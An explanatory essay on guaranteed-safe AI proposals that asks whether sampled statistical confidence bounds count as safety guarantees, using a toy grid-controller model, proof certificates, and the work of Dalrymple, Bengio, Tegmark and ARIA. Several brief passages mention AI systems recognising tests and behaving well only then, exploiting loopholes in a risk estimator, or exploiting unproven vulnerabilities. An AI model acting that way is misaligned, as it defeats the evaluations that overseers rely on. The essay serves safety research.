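# Whether Sampled Confidence Bounds Count as Safety Guarantees in Guaranteed-Safe AI Proposals

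## Guaranteed-safe AI, statistical model checking and the two probabilities in a sampled bound

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals under which developers would release a powerful AI system only with a quantitative guarantee of its safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defined and named the family. Dalrymple and colleagues object that testers and red-teamers (people who deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour) find some failures but cannot quantify the ones they miss. Makers of aircraft and nuclear plants must meet far stricter standards, and Dalrymple and colleagues want standards at least as strict for makers of dangerous AI.

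The number can come from a mathematical proof or from simulation. In a simulation, researchers run a model of the world many times, count the disasters, and report an upper limit on their probability at, say, 95% confidence. People disagree about whether such a limit deserves the word "guarantee", partly because it involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse, the probability of disaster and the confidence level.

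The scheme has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states formally which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier computes, or at least bounds, how likely the system is to break the specification in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by strength, from none at all to a proof short enough for people to read. The AI system may be a neural network whose inner workings nobody understands, since the guarantee concerns only what the system does in the model.

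All this is still an aspiration for the most capable general-purpose systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that current methods could not give strong assurances about how such systems behave. Narrower uses look more tractable. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run a programme called Safeguarded AI since mid-2024, and one of its regular examples is controlling an electricity grid.

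### A grid controller as a Markov chain

An electricity grid has to match supply and demand from moment to moment. When they differ, the grid's frequency moves away from its target (50 hertz in Europe), and a large enough deviation causes a blackout. Wind power makes this harder because forecasts of its output are often wrong. Weeks after the blackout in Spain and Portugal, Dalrymple (2025) proposed, in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, AI controllers that would, among other things, decide when to charge and discharge batteries.

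This example puts such a controller in about the smallest useful world model. Each run of the model is one episode in which the wind departs from the forecast. At each five-minute step the grid is in one of four states, and the table gives the probability of each next state, using invented numbers.

| Current state | to balanced | to strained | to settled | to violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
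| Strained | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4964 | 0.0036 |

"Settled" means that the episode has ended without harm. "Violated" means that the frequency has strayed more than 0.1 hertz from its target. Both states are final. A model of this form is a Markov chain, which is a list of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them that depend only on the present state. These probabilities already reflect the controller's decisions, so a worse controller would have a number larger than 0.0036 in the last column.

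The safety specification requires that the grid never enter the violated state. The violation probability, p, is the probability that a single run starting from the balanced state breaks this specification. p is a fixed property of the model, whether or not anyone knows its value.

The probability p also depends on how long a run lasts. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) analyzes a model power network with two parts, each of which must keep its energy level within a fixed range. The probability of staying in range for 100 steps is 1 from most of the permitted starting points, but the probability of staying in range indefinitely is 0 from all of them. A grid operator therefore can't use a bound on p without knowing the length of time it covers.

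### Bounding the violation probability by covering every run

In the toy grid, anybody can find p with pencil and paper. Write x for the probability of ending in violation from balanced, and y for the same probability from strained. The table gives two equations:

x = 0.2y

y = 0.5x + 0.0036

The solution is x = 0.0008 and y = 0.004, so p is 0.0008, or eight violations in ten thousand episodes. This calculation needs no simulation because the equations cover every possible run, including those that switch between balanced and strained fifty times before they end. Exact probabilistic model checking does the same for models with many states, using programs such as PRISM and Storm, which usually approximate the solution in repeated steps.

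Often an operator only needs assurance that p is at most some bound ε. A certificate, which is an object that lets someone else check a result without repeating the search for it, can provide this. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) showed how to produce one for problems of this sort. Every state is assigned a number, with 1 for violated, such that each state's number is at least the average of its successors' numbers, weighted by their probabilities. For the grid, we can assign 0.001 to balanced, 0.005 to strained and 0 to settled. From balanced the average is 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001, which is no more than 0.001. From strained it is 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.0036 = 0.0041, which is less than 0.005. Both checks succeed, which proves that p ≤ 0.001.

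This is a proof because the starting number is at least as large as the average number after one step, and therefore after any number of steps. That average can't be smaller than the share of runs in the violated state, because each of those runs contributes 1. If someone wrote numbers that were too low, such as 0.0007 for balanced and 0.0035 for strained, the check would fail at the strained state, where the average comes to 0.00395. The check goes state by state and doesn't depend on how the numbers were found. Chatterjee and colleagues proved the method correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and used it to generate a small, verified checking program.

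The drawback of avoiding sampling is that computing time can rise sharply with the size of the model. In *Balancing Wind and Batteries*, Badings, Hartmanns and colleagues (2021) built a more realistic version of the grid. They used five years of German data to estimate a 41-state Markov chain for the error in the wind forecast, and attached it to a three-node grid with one generator, one wind farm and one battery. A program then worked through the feasible control actions and wind changes over the next few minutes to find the schedule with the smallest expected frequency deviation. They chose this method over sampling because they thought such a critical problem called for stronger guarantees. With one battery and a fifteen-minute horizon, each decision took about 2 seconds on a laptop. With a second battery, it took 224 seconds, most of the 300 seconds available between decisions.

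The model grows exponentially with the horizon and with the precision of the control settings. Adding components also multiplies the number of states. Three wind farms with 41 error states each make 68,921 combinations, and two batteries with 100 charge levels each bring the total to about 689 million, without counting transmission lines or customers. If the controller is a large neural network, it may be intractable to write down what it does in each of those states. In *Safeguarded AI*, the ARIA programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann concedes that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach, and looks to certificates that an AI system finds and a small program checks.

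### Bounding the violation probability by sampling runs

Statistical model checking draws random runs from the model, records which of them break the specification, and applies a statistical method to the tally, so it doesn't need a list of states. The survey *UPPAAL-SMC* (2012) describes the approach as a trade-off between testing and formal verification, and says it is sometimes the only option.

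Statistical model checking is popular for two practical reasons. First, a simulator has to store only the current state of the run, so its memory use does not grow with the number of states. Second, the model can be a black box. Legay and Delahaye (2010) write in *Statistical Model Checking* that the method requires only that the system be executable, so it also applies to systems with infinitely many states and systems whose inner workings nobody can inspect. A neural controller qualifies as long as it returns an action when given a state.

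The simplest sampled bound comes from a series of runs with no failures. Suppose that p is in fact greater than ε. A single run is then clean with probability 1 − p, which is less than 1 − ε. The runs are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and the chance that all n runs are clean is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. Now choose n large enough that

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ

where δ is the error allowance, the highest probability of a wrong bound that the user will put up with. A system whose violation probability exceeds ε then has less than a δ chance of getting through n runs without a failure. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that −ln(1 − ε) is slightly larger than ε, it is enough to have

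n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is 2.9957, and the formula gives 2,996 runs. The exact inequality gives 2,995. After that many clean runs, the verifier may report that p is at most 0.001 with confidence 1 − δ, or 95%. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of states, so the same number of runs is enough for four states or 689 million.

In the toy grid, the true p is 0.0008, so the controller meets the bound of 0.001. But its chance of getting through 2,995 runs without a violation is 0.9992 to the power 2,995, or about 9%, so the test rejects it about 91% of the time. These rejections do not violate the limit set by δ, which applies only to the chance of approving a bad controller. But they make the failure-free test practical only for systems that are a good deal safer than the bound.

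When some runs do fail, the standard tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, recommend it over its rivals. For k failures in n runs, the interval is

[ B(δ/2; k, n − k + 1), B(1 − δ/2; k + 1, n − k) ]

where B(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters a and b (the value below which a share q of that distribution lies). The upper end has a plain meaning. It is the value of p at which a tally of k failures or fewer would have a probability of exactly δ/2. For safety only the upper end matters, so a verifier can spend the whole error allowance there and report B(1 − δ; k + 1, n − k). With k = 0 this reduces to 1 − δ^(1/n), which is the failure-free formula again.

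Two failures in 2,995 runs, a typical result for the toy controller, give an upper bound of about 0.0021. To report 0.001 with two failures, the verifier would have needed roughly 6,300 runs. If the controller's true p is 0.0008, the verifier needs something like 70,000 runs for an even chance of reporting a bound of 0.001, because the gap between 0.0008 and 0.001 is so small. Legay and Delahaye list this among the method's weaknesses, noting that the method works for systems whose true probability is well away from the threshold.

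The verifier has to fix n in advance. Budde and colleagues point out that recomputing the interval after every run and stopping as soon as the result looks good breaks the promised confidence level, because the stopping time then depends on lucky streaks. Users who want to stop early can instead use Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which Legay and Delahaye describe. The user names two values of p, say 0.0005 and 0.001. After each run, the test compares how probable the results so far would be under each value, and it stops when the ratio crosses one of two limits set by the tolerated error rates. The range between the two values is called the indifference region, and the user accepts either verdict if p falls there.

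Many papers and tools use a third formula, the Okamoto bound. It gives the number of runs after which the observed failure rate lies within a distance h of the true p, on either side, with probability at least 1 − δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2h²)

Here h is the half-width of the interval. Papers often write ε for this half-width, as Budde and colleagues do, which makes the formula easy to confuse with the failure-free one. From here on, ε means only the bound on p. With h = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the Okamoto bound requires 18,445 runs, while Clopper–Pearson needs at most 9,701. With h = 0.001, the Okamoto bound requires about 1.84 million runs, some six hundred times the 2,995 required by the failure-free test. The Okamoto bound doesn't take advantage of p being close to zero, which is nearly always the case of interest in safety work.

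Sampling also needs a probability for everything that happens in the model, and more runs cannot remove that need. Sometimes a modeller would rather not supply one. For example, the grid's neighbours may or may not cut their exports, and nobody has a defensible figure for how often. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour this way, as a set of possibilities without probabilities, each of which the verifier must check. The certificates of Chatterjee and colleagues can handle such choices by bounding p for the worst of them, but a sampler has no distribution to draw from. In their experiments, Budde and colleagues resolved such choices uniformly at random. That is reasonable for comparing statistical methods, but it would only show how a grid fares when its neighbours choose at random, not when they behave as badly as the model allows.

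### How often the system fails and how often the method misleads

A sampled bound therefore comes with two small numbers. The bound ε is the claimed maximum probability that an episode on the grid ends in violation, here one in a thousand. The error allowance δ limits the probability that the testing procedure produces a false bound. If a hundred teams each tested a controller whose violation probability was slightly above 0.001, about five of them would see 2,995 clean runs and report a false bound, though their controllers would be no safer than the other ninety-five.

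Statisticians express the same idea as coverage, the fraction of repeated uses in which an interval contains the true value. A statistical method is sound if its coverage never falls below the stated confidence level for any value of p. The Clopper–Pearson and Okamoto methods are sound in this sense, but many widely used tools rely on methods that are not.

Reducing ε also takes far more runs than reducing δ. With ε held at 0.001, cutting δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises the number of clean runs a verifier needs from 2,995 to about 13,800. Cutting ε to one in a million instead, with δ held at 0.05, raises it to about three million. Each tenfold reduction in δ adds about 2,300 runs when ε is 0.001, whereas each tenfold reduction in ε at a fixed δ multiplies the number of runs by ten, and no finite number of clean runs can bring ε to zero.

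The certificate with 0.001 for balanced and 0.005 for strained proves that p ≤ 0.001, the same bound that the 2,995 clean runs would support. The proved bound is still probabilistic, since it allows the grid to fail once in a thousand episodes. But it has no δ, because it doesn't depend on a random sample that could have been misleading. Proofs can still be wrong for other reasons. Chatterjee and colleagues list programming bugs, faulty algorithms, rounding errors and mistakes in borrowed software among the hazards of model checkers, and a separate checker exists to catch them. These are not sampling errors, so δ doesn't measure them in sampled bounds either.

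Whether a safety guarantee may be a probability instead of a certainty is a separate question from whether that probability may come from sampling or must be proved. Dalrymple argues in an article on blackouts that "probably safe" is not good enough for power grids, which could be an objection to any probabilistic guarantee (to ε) or only to sampled ones (to δ). The first reading would rule out the certificate above as well as the simulations. It would also be hard to reconcile with ARIA's own programme, since Ammann gives an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to doing nothing, as an example of a specification. The second reading would rule out only sampled probabilities and would still allow proved ones. *The Singapore Consensus* treats formal verification, with its 100% guarantee under stated assumptions, as a special case of quantitative assurance, which suggests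 that it also leaves room for guarantees short of certainty.

There are three positions on whether a sampled bound counts as a guarantee. The first is that it does, because the user can make δ as small as anyone could reasonably want. The second is that only a proof others can check counts, because a bound that may be false due to an unlucky sample is still a form of testing. The third is that the distinction hardly matters, because sampled and proven bounds both describe the world model, whose own errors are likely to be far larger than δ.

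## Why guaranteed-safe AI proponents accept a bounded probability of failure

Dalrymple and colleagues use two standards for a guarantee in their founding paper on guaranteed-safe AI. In the abstract, the verifier supplies an auditable proof certificate, but in Definition 3.1 they accept a weaker guarantee.

Under that definition, an AI system is guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that meets three conditions. The safety specification must state how much risk society will tolerate, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model must include every future effect relevant to the specification, and should be conservative where possible. The verifier must show that the system meets the specification with a "proof certificate, probabilistic bound, asymptotic guarantee, or other comparable assurance".

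An asymptotic guarantee means that an estimate will approach the right answer as computing time grows, but it sets no limit on the error at any finite time. A sampled bound is stronger because it has a known error allowance after a finite number of runs, so it would be odd if the definition included asymptotic guarantees but excluded sampled bounds. However, "probabilistic bound" could mean either a bound that holds with some probability or a bound that certainly holds on a probability. Just before the definition, Dalrymple and colleagues refer to a "reliable and sound upper bound" on the probability of a violation, which favours the second reading. They offer asymptotic estimates as a fallback, especially when nobody can find a proof or formally define the desired behaviour.

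The definition is broad because the paper's seventeen authors wanted to bring several existing research agendas under one name. Some of them had already argued in print that only proof was sufficient, while others were working on estimates.

### Where a sampled bound falls on the verifier scale

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Level | What the verifier provides |
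|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Tests generated at random from a template |
| 4 | An automated search for failures that looks only at the system's responses |
| 5 | The same search, looking at the system's internal states too |
| 6 | Probabilistic inference that would reach every possible input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Level 6, starting where failures seem most likely |
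| 8 | Level 7, with a formula for how much of the state space is still unexplored after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound bound: the true probability of failure is at or below the stated value |
| 10 | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Proponents write that strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10. They add in a footnote that level 9 is enough for formal proofs, since a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof that no human could follow.

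Level 9 allows a nonzero probability of failure, and the certificate for the toy grid reaches it with a bound of 0.001. The 2,995 clean simulation runs don't reach level 9 because it doesn't allow for δ, the chance that sampling produces a false bound.

Whether a sampler meets level 8 is harder to decide. It has a formula for what it has achieved after a finite time, but the formula isn't about unexplored states. In the larger grid with 689 million states, 2,995 episodes of ten steps each would visit at most 0.004% of them. Clean runs limit the total probability of runs that end in violation, however many states those runs pass through. A generous reader could connect this limit to unexplored states by weighting each state by how often runs visit it. Even then, level 8 includes the targeted search of level 7, which a plain sampler doesn't perform.

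Dalrymple, the first director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, worded level 8 more loosely in the programme's 2024 thesis. There, level 8 covers methods that estimate conditional probabilities and have practical error bounds after a finite time. Dalrymple has in mind neural networks trained to make these estimates, but a sampled bound fits this description much better than it fits the original wording.

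The more formal definition in Appendix B of the founding paper leaves even more room for sampled bounds. It defines a verifier as an algorithm that takes an AI system and a world model, "computes or estimates" how well the system meets the specification, and returns a set of numbers between 0 and 1. The system passes if the set falls within a permitted range. A footnote adds that the verifier may be probabilistic, in which case it takes a random vector as an extra input. A statistical model checker fits this definition. The random vector determines the wind in every run, and the output is the interval from 0 to 0.001. An earlier version of the paper gives the same definition in its Appendix A, with an identically worded footnote.

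The formal definition puts no limit on how often a probabilistic verifier may be wrong. A developer could choose δ = 0.5, stop after 693 clean runs and report a bound of 0.001. The same footnote also permits verifiers that refine their answers indefinitely, provided successive answers are nested. Sampled bounds generally aren't nested, because they fall after a clean run and rise after a violation. If run 2,996 ended in violation, the 95% bound would rise from 0.001 to about 0.0016. A sampler therefore fits the appendix only if its user fixes the number of runs beforehand.

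Both sides can cite the founding paper because a sampled bound satisfies the formal definition and probably satisfies Definition 3.1, but falls short of the levels the paper requires for strong guarantees.

### A million miles without intervention

In the founding paper on guaranteed-safe AI, Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. They write that we can conclude its failure rate is "probably" below one per million miles in the same operating conditions.

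"Probably" is barely accurate, because a million miles without a failure gives only 63% confidence that the car's true rate is below one failure per million miles. If the rate were exactly one per million and failures occurred independently, the car would still have a probability of e⁻¹, or about 37%, of passing the test. For 95% confidence, it would need about three million miles without a failure, and for 99%, about 4.6 million. Alternatively, the developer could keep the test at a million miles and report, with 95% confidence, a rate below three per million.

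Dalrymple and colleagues worry that the test conditions may not last. Human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them, and then evidence from a million miles of driving would no longer apply. They call the assumptions behind inferences from such evidence unreasonable, and this is one of their main reasons for wanting a world model.

When a verifier simulates a world model, the test conditions match the model's conditions by construction. If real drivers behave differently, the model is wrong. That error would equally undermine a proof about the same model, so it isn't an objection to sampling itself.

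Proponents also mention a way to get more out of limited testing. If two redundant components each fail with probability at most 1/n, and their failures are independent, both fail together with probability at most 1/n². A car that detects obstacles separately by camera and by laser might qualify. A developer testing the pair directly would need about three million clean runs to bound the joint failure probability at one in a million with 95% confidence. Testing each component to one in a thousand, with the 5% error allowance split between them, takes about 7,400 clean runs in total. The saving depends entirely on independence, which these tests do not establish. Fog, for instance, might blind both sensors.

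### Why accept any probability of failure

A zero-failure standard would rule out most of the systems that guaranteed-safe AI is meant for. In the toy grid example, a strained grid ends in violation with probability 0.0036 at each step because the wind is unpredictable. If no controller can reduce that probability to zero, a specification that requires zero rules out even the best one. The world model in the formal definition therefore returns probability distributions over what happens next.

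Society also tends to express its tolerance for accidents as a frequency. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as an example. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They want regulators to set a societal risk curve, which is the number of events of each size that is acceptable per year. A grid regulator might, for example, accept a local blackout every few years and a national one every few centuries. A developer can show compliance with such a curve only by giving probabilities.

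The model and the specification are also uncertain. In another footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that has some small probability of being wrong at each step. If that probability is one in a million and the grid model runs in five-minute steps, or 105,120 steps a year, even a flawless proof that the controller never breaks the specification would give only about a 90% assurance that it gets through a real year safely. The specification is uncertain because "harm" has borderline cases, so a verifier may have to work with a probability distribution over several formal definitions of it.

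These are all reasons to accept ε, a stated probability of failure, and they would apply equally if every such probability came with a proof. The argument for accepting δ is feasibility. Proving even simple properties of ordinary software takes highly specialised labour, and Dalrymple and colleagues describe weaker guarantees as alternatives for when a direct proof is out of reach. They also hope to train AI systems that do only mathematics and computer science to take over most of that labour. If proofs become much easier to produce, there will be less reason to accept weaker guarantees.

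Agustin Martinez Suñé wrote in an online forum that guaranteed safety requires only a quantifiable bound on the probability of failure. He was replying to a critic who had written that its advocates mostly believe in proofs that effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%. He added that a formal proof of the bound would be very powerful, but that a procedure that computes the bound with known convergence rates would also count. The binomial formulas behind sampled bounds supply such rates, so his comment is about as close as any proponent comes to endorsing sampled bounds outright. It is only a forum comment, though, and he did not co-write the founding paper.

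### Bengio's bounds on the probability of harm

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the founding paper, has gone furthest in developing a guarantee that may fail. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio objects that ordinary safety tests are spot checks, and that an AI system may recognise a test and behave well during it. Bengio's alternative is to estimate an upper bound on the probability of harm each time the AI system proposes an action, and to block the action if the bound is too high.

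*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), the accompanying paper, gives the mathematics. It considers a set of theories of the world that all fit the data, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. Going with the majority of theories could miss a danger if the correct one is in the minority. The highest estimate of risk from any theory in the set can't be too low, since it is at least as high as the correct theory's estimate. But a large enough set will always include a theory that rates everything as dangerous, so the guardrail has to exclude the least plausible theories without excluding the correct one.

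Let w be the true theory's weight before any data arrive. Bayes' rule updates this weight with each observation. Bengio and colleagues prove that the inverse of the weight does not increase on average, so the chance that the inverse ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. This means that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δw. The guardrail keeps each theory whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all more plausible ones. This combined weight is never more than 1, so if α is less than δw, then with the same probability the guardrail always keeps the true theory. The highest probability of harm among the remaining theories is then an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

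Bengio and colleagues describe their bounds as "not hard bounds". Unlike the δ of a sampled bound, their δ limits the chance that real-world observations will point the guardrail to the wrong theory, and more simulation does not reduce it. Their bound has an advantage over the Clopper–Pearson interval because it holds for all times at once, so a user can check the result after every observation without invalidating the guarantee.

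The guarantee requires a cautious guardrail. If the true theory starts with a weight w of one in a million and δ is 0.05, α has to be below 5 in 100 million, so the guardrail must take into account many theories that are almost certainly wrong. The user also has to assume a value for w, because nobody knows which theory is true.

Bengio and colleagues tested this on a toy problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions with unknown rewards. If a reward exceeds a threshold, an explosion kills the agent and ends the episode, which mimics a conflict between profit and safety. The 1,024 candidate theories started with equal weights, so 95% confidence would require α below about 0.00005. Over 10,000 episodes per setting, guardrails with α close to zero rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. Guardrails with α close to 1 rejected few actions, and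 the agent died often. Settings in between did about as well as a simple average over all the theories, which provides no bound.

A bound can hold up well on average and still fail for the more dangerous actions. With large values of α, the estimates were at or above the true probability of harm far more often overall than the theory guaranteed, but they were usually too low for actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5. The high overall rate came from the less dangerous actions, where a mistake would have mattered less.

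All of this also assumes exact Bayesian calculations, which are possible for 1,024 theories but infeasible for a realistic world model. Bengio proposes training neural networks to approximate them. More computing power would bring the approximation closer to the exact answer, so safety could improve as AI systems become more powerful. This is an asymptotic guarantee, which is allowed under Definition 3.1, but it does not establish how large the error is at any given time. Bengio and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, along with the possibility that the agent will learn to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator.

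### Tegmark and Omohundro's insistence on proof

By contrast, Tegmark and Omohundro, who also co-authored the founding paper, started by arguing in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that mathematical proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all domains. They propose hardware that refuses to run any program without a machine-checkable proof that it meets the relevant specification. The programs would generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. AI systems would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs attached.

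Their argument assumes an intelligent adversary. No AI system, however clever, can prove a false theorem, and checking a proof takes little compute. Where no proof of safety exists, they think malicious AGIs will very likely find and exploit the vulnerability. If they are right, the same problem applies to the failure probability ε. Random wind might make a controller violate its safety specification once in a thousand episodes, but an attacker who can choose the conditions might cause a violation every time. A proved bound of 0.001 would be no more reassuring than a sampled one unless the world model included the attacker.

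Tegmark has proposed a legal standard weaker than proof. In a talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, he first describes the goal as making harm impossible under the laws of physics, then proposes a ban on AGI without provable safety bounds, or "without quantitative safety bounds at least". He compares this to the rules for medicines, which companies may not sell without figures on how many people will suffer side effects. Tegmark and Omohundro make the same comparison in their paper, where they say that drug companies have to "prove" safety to government-appointed experts. But drug companies do this with clinical trials, which test samples of patients, so the resulting figures have error allowances like any other sampled bound. The two standards in Tegmark's talk are compatible if proof is the goal and a quantitative bound is the legal minimum.

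### ARIA's programme from 2024 to 2026

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme begins with how companies usually evaluate AI models. An evaluator puts a finite set of questions to the model, samples its answers and estimates how often they are unsafe. Dalrymple objects that users will ask questions outside the set. The thesis instead proposes a guarantee that, for each of an infinite family of plausible starting conditions, at most some percentage of the resulting trajectories are unsafe.

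Both schemes therefore permit some rate of failure, and the improvement is that the bound must hold for every starting condition, which is hard to establish by sampling. For example, a grid controller might work perfectly except in one starting condition out of ten thousand, where it always fails. Random sampling of starting conditions would give an average violation probability of 0.0001, so the controller would very likely pass a bound of 0.001. It would not meet Dalrymple's guarantee, because every trajectory from that one condition is unsafe.

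Dalrymple relaxed the requirements within the year. The first version of the thesis appeared in February 2024, and version 1.1 extended the programme "beyond sound bounds" to estimates that are correct only in the limit, provided that they incorporate adversarial training. This extension covers levels 7 to 9 on the verifier scale, and level 7 is below what the founding paper requires for strong guarantees.

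The thesis also describes a plan for making random results checkable. Dalrymple mainly wanted ordinary certificates, which a simple program can verify. But nobody knew whether these would be feasible, so the programme was also exploring "certificates" (Dalrymple's quotation marks) that record the steps of a randomised algorithm. Some of these algorithms would be correct only in the limit. Others would be "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory for a result that is within a stated tolerance with at least a stated probability. Sampled estimates are a standard example. The checker confirms that each step is valid and that the random numbers came from a random beacon, a public source of numbers that nobody can predict or choose.

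The beacon would stop a developer from trying many sets of random numbers and reporting only a favorable one. Suppose a controller's violation probability is slightly above 0.001, so that it has about a 5% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a violation. A developer who secretly tries twenty different sets of random numbers has a 64% chance of finding at least one that produces no violations. If the developer must commit to a controller and a number of runs before the beacon publishes its next number, there is only one try, and the chance of passing stays at about 5%.

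By May 2026 the programme had shifted its aim to making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, explains that ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for formal modelling and verification because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected. The machine-learning area, which was meant to develop the asymptotic estimates, no longer exists. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers (verifiers that stand between an AI system and the world) is less likely than before.

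The plan still uses probabilities. Ammann wants to extend formal verification from deterministic models to probabilistic ones, and then to models whose probabilities are themselves imprecise. The new thesis lists certificates ranging from logical proofs produced by automated solvers to certificates closely related to the one for the toy grid. One of the latter is the reach-avoid supermartingale, which also assigns a number to each state and limits how that number may change on average. A neural network supplies the numbers when there are too many states to fill in by hand. A bound obtained this way has an ε but no δ. Ammann's list does not include recorded runs of randomised algorithms.

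## The case for counting a sampled bound as a guarantee

Once both sides accept the world model, a sampled bound differs from a proved one mainly in δ, the probability that the sampled bound is wrong. Defenders of sampled bounds can argue that reducing δ to nearly zero takes little extra computation.

### The price of a smaller error allowance

The failure-free formula, n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε, requires a number of clean runs that grows in proportion to 1/ε but only logarithmically in 1/δ. The table gives this number.

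| | ε = one in a thousand | ε = one in a million | ε = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.05 | 3,000 | 3.0 million | 3.0 billion |
| δ = 0.01 | 4,600 | 4.6 million | 4.6 billion |
| δ = one in a billion | 20,700 | 20.7 million | 20.7 billion |

With ε at one in a million, lowering δ from one in a hundred to one in a billion multiplies the number of runs required by 4.5 and makes a false bound ten million times less likely. But lowering ε a thousandfold multiplies the number of runs by a thousand.

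A regulator with many systems to approve gains most from a very small δ, the maximum probability that a sampled bound is false. Among a thousand bounds at 95% confidence, up to fifty could be false on average. If δ is one in a billion for each bound, the chance that any of the thousand is false is at most one in a million.

The extra runs make even a controller that meets the bound more likely to fail the test. Suppose its violation probability is one in ten million, a tenth of the bound of one in a million. It completes 4.6 million runs without a violation 63% of the time, but 20.7 million only 13% of the time. The verifier can solve this by allowing a few failures. If the verifier decides in advance to accept up to five violations in 34 million runs, δ stays below one in a billion and the same controller passes about 87% of the time. This takes only about seven times as many runs as the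 original test at 99% confidence.

Existing tools show the same pattern. *BaB-prob* (2025) describes a verifier for neural networks that estimates some of its probabilities by sampling, because calculating them directly takes too long. Its results hold with more than 99.99% confidence on nearly all the problems tried. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a tool that puts lower bounds on how often language models misbehave. With 300 sampled prompts per task, raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% lowered each bound by only one or two percentage points.

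### How long the simulations take

A bound of one in a billion at 99% confidence takes 4.6 billion runs without a failure. Each episode on the toy grid lasts at least five minutes, so a real grid would need more than 43,000 years to produce that many. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this point about testing life-critical software in real time. A simulator can run faster than real time. At a millisecond a run, one processor would finish in about 53 days and a thousand processors in under two hours. Lowering δ from 1% to one in a billion would raise the time for a thousand processors to about six hours.

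This calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If all thousand processors start from the same random seed, they will all produce the same 4.6 million runs, which support a bound of one in a million instead of one in a billion. A controller that learns from one run to the next also breaks the assumption, since its violation probability may change between runs.

The random numbers have to be good enough too. Computers usually generate them with a fixed formula, and a generator with only 32 bits of state repeats itself after at most 4.3 billion numbers. It would therefore repeat before the end of 4.6 billion runs, even if each run used only one number. Modern generators have far longer cycles, but the theorem behind δ applies to truly random draws, so users still have to trust that the generator is an adequate substitute.

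The third assumption, a fast simulator, is the most demanding. If a run takes a second instead of a millisecond, the thousand processors need 53 days. Language models are slower still. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certified a defence that has to recognise harmful prompts even after an attacker alters them. It used a million samples for each of 50 prompts, at 99% confidence per prompt, and the work took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors. A million samples with no failures support a bound of only 4.6 in a million. At the same speed, reaching one in a billion for all 50 prompts would take those eight processors about 177 years.

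Researchers can reduce the number of samples they need through importance sampling, which makes failures more common and then corrects for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies it by altering a language model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version, sampling responses from that version, and weighting each one by how likely the original model was to give it. This method needs fewer samples, but Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) object in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that its estimates come without any guarantee of accuracy. A defender of sampled bounds can't simply adopt the method to reduce sampling, because the argument for those bounds depends on a δ that users can trust.

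### Randomised tests of whether a number is prime

For decades, mathematicians and cryptographers have relied on a procedure with a known chance of error. Rabin (1980), in *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality*, showed how to test whether a very large number is prime by picking other numbers at random. The method, now called the Miller–Rabin test, builds on earlier work by Gary Miller.

The usual form of the test takes an odd number n and halves n − 1 until the result, m, is odd. It picks a random b between 1 and n, raises it to the power m, and keeps the remainder after dividing by n. It then squares the remainder repeatedly, reducing it modulo n each time, until the exponent on b reaches n − 1. If n is prime, the sequence of remainders must either start with 1 or contain n − 1 before the final term. A sequence that does neither proves that n is composite, and b is called a witness.

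For n = 561, n − 1 is 560, or 16 × 35. With b = 2, the remainders for the exponents 35, 70, 140, 280 and 560 are 263, 166, 67, 1 and 1. The sequence doesn't start with 1 and never reaches 560, so 561 is composite. The sequence also reveals the factor 33, which divides both 67 − 1 = 66 and 561.

Rabin proved that for every composite number above 4, at least three quarters of the possible choices of b are witnesses. A composite number therefore passes k independent rounds of the test with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ. The three-quarters bound can hardly be improved, since Rabin reports that only 75.13% of the choices are witnesses for 652,969,351 (271 × 811 × 2,971). Thirty rounds bring the error probability below one in a billion billion, which Rabin thought small compared with how often computers themselves make errors.

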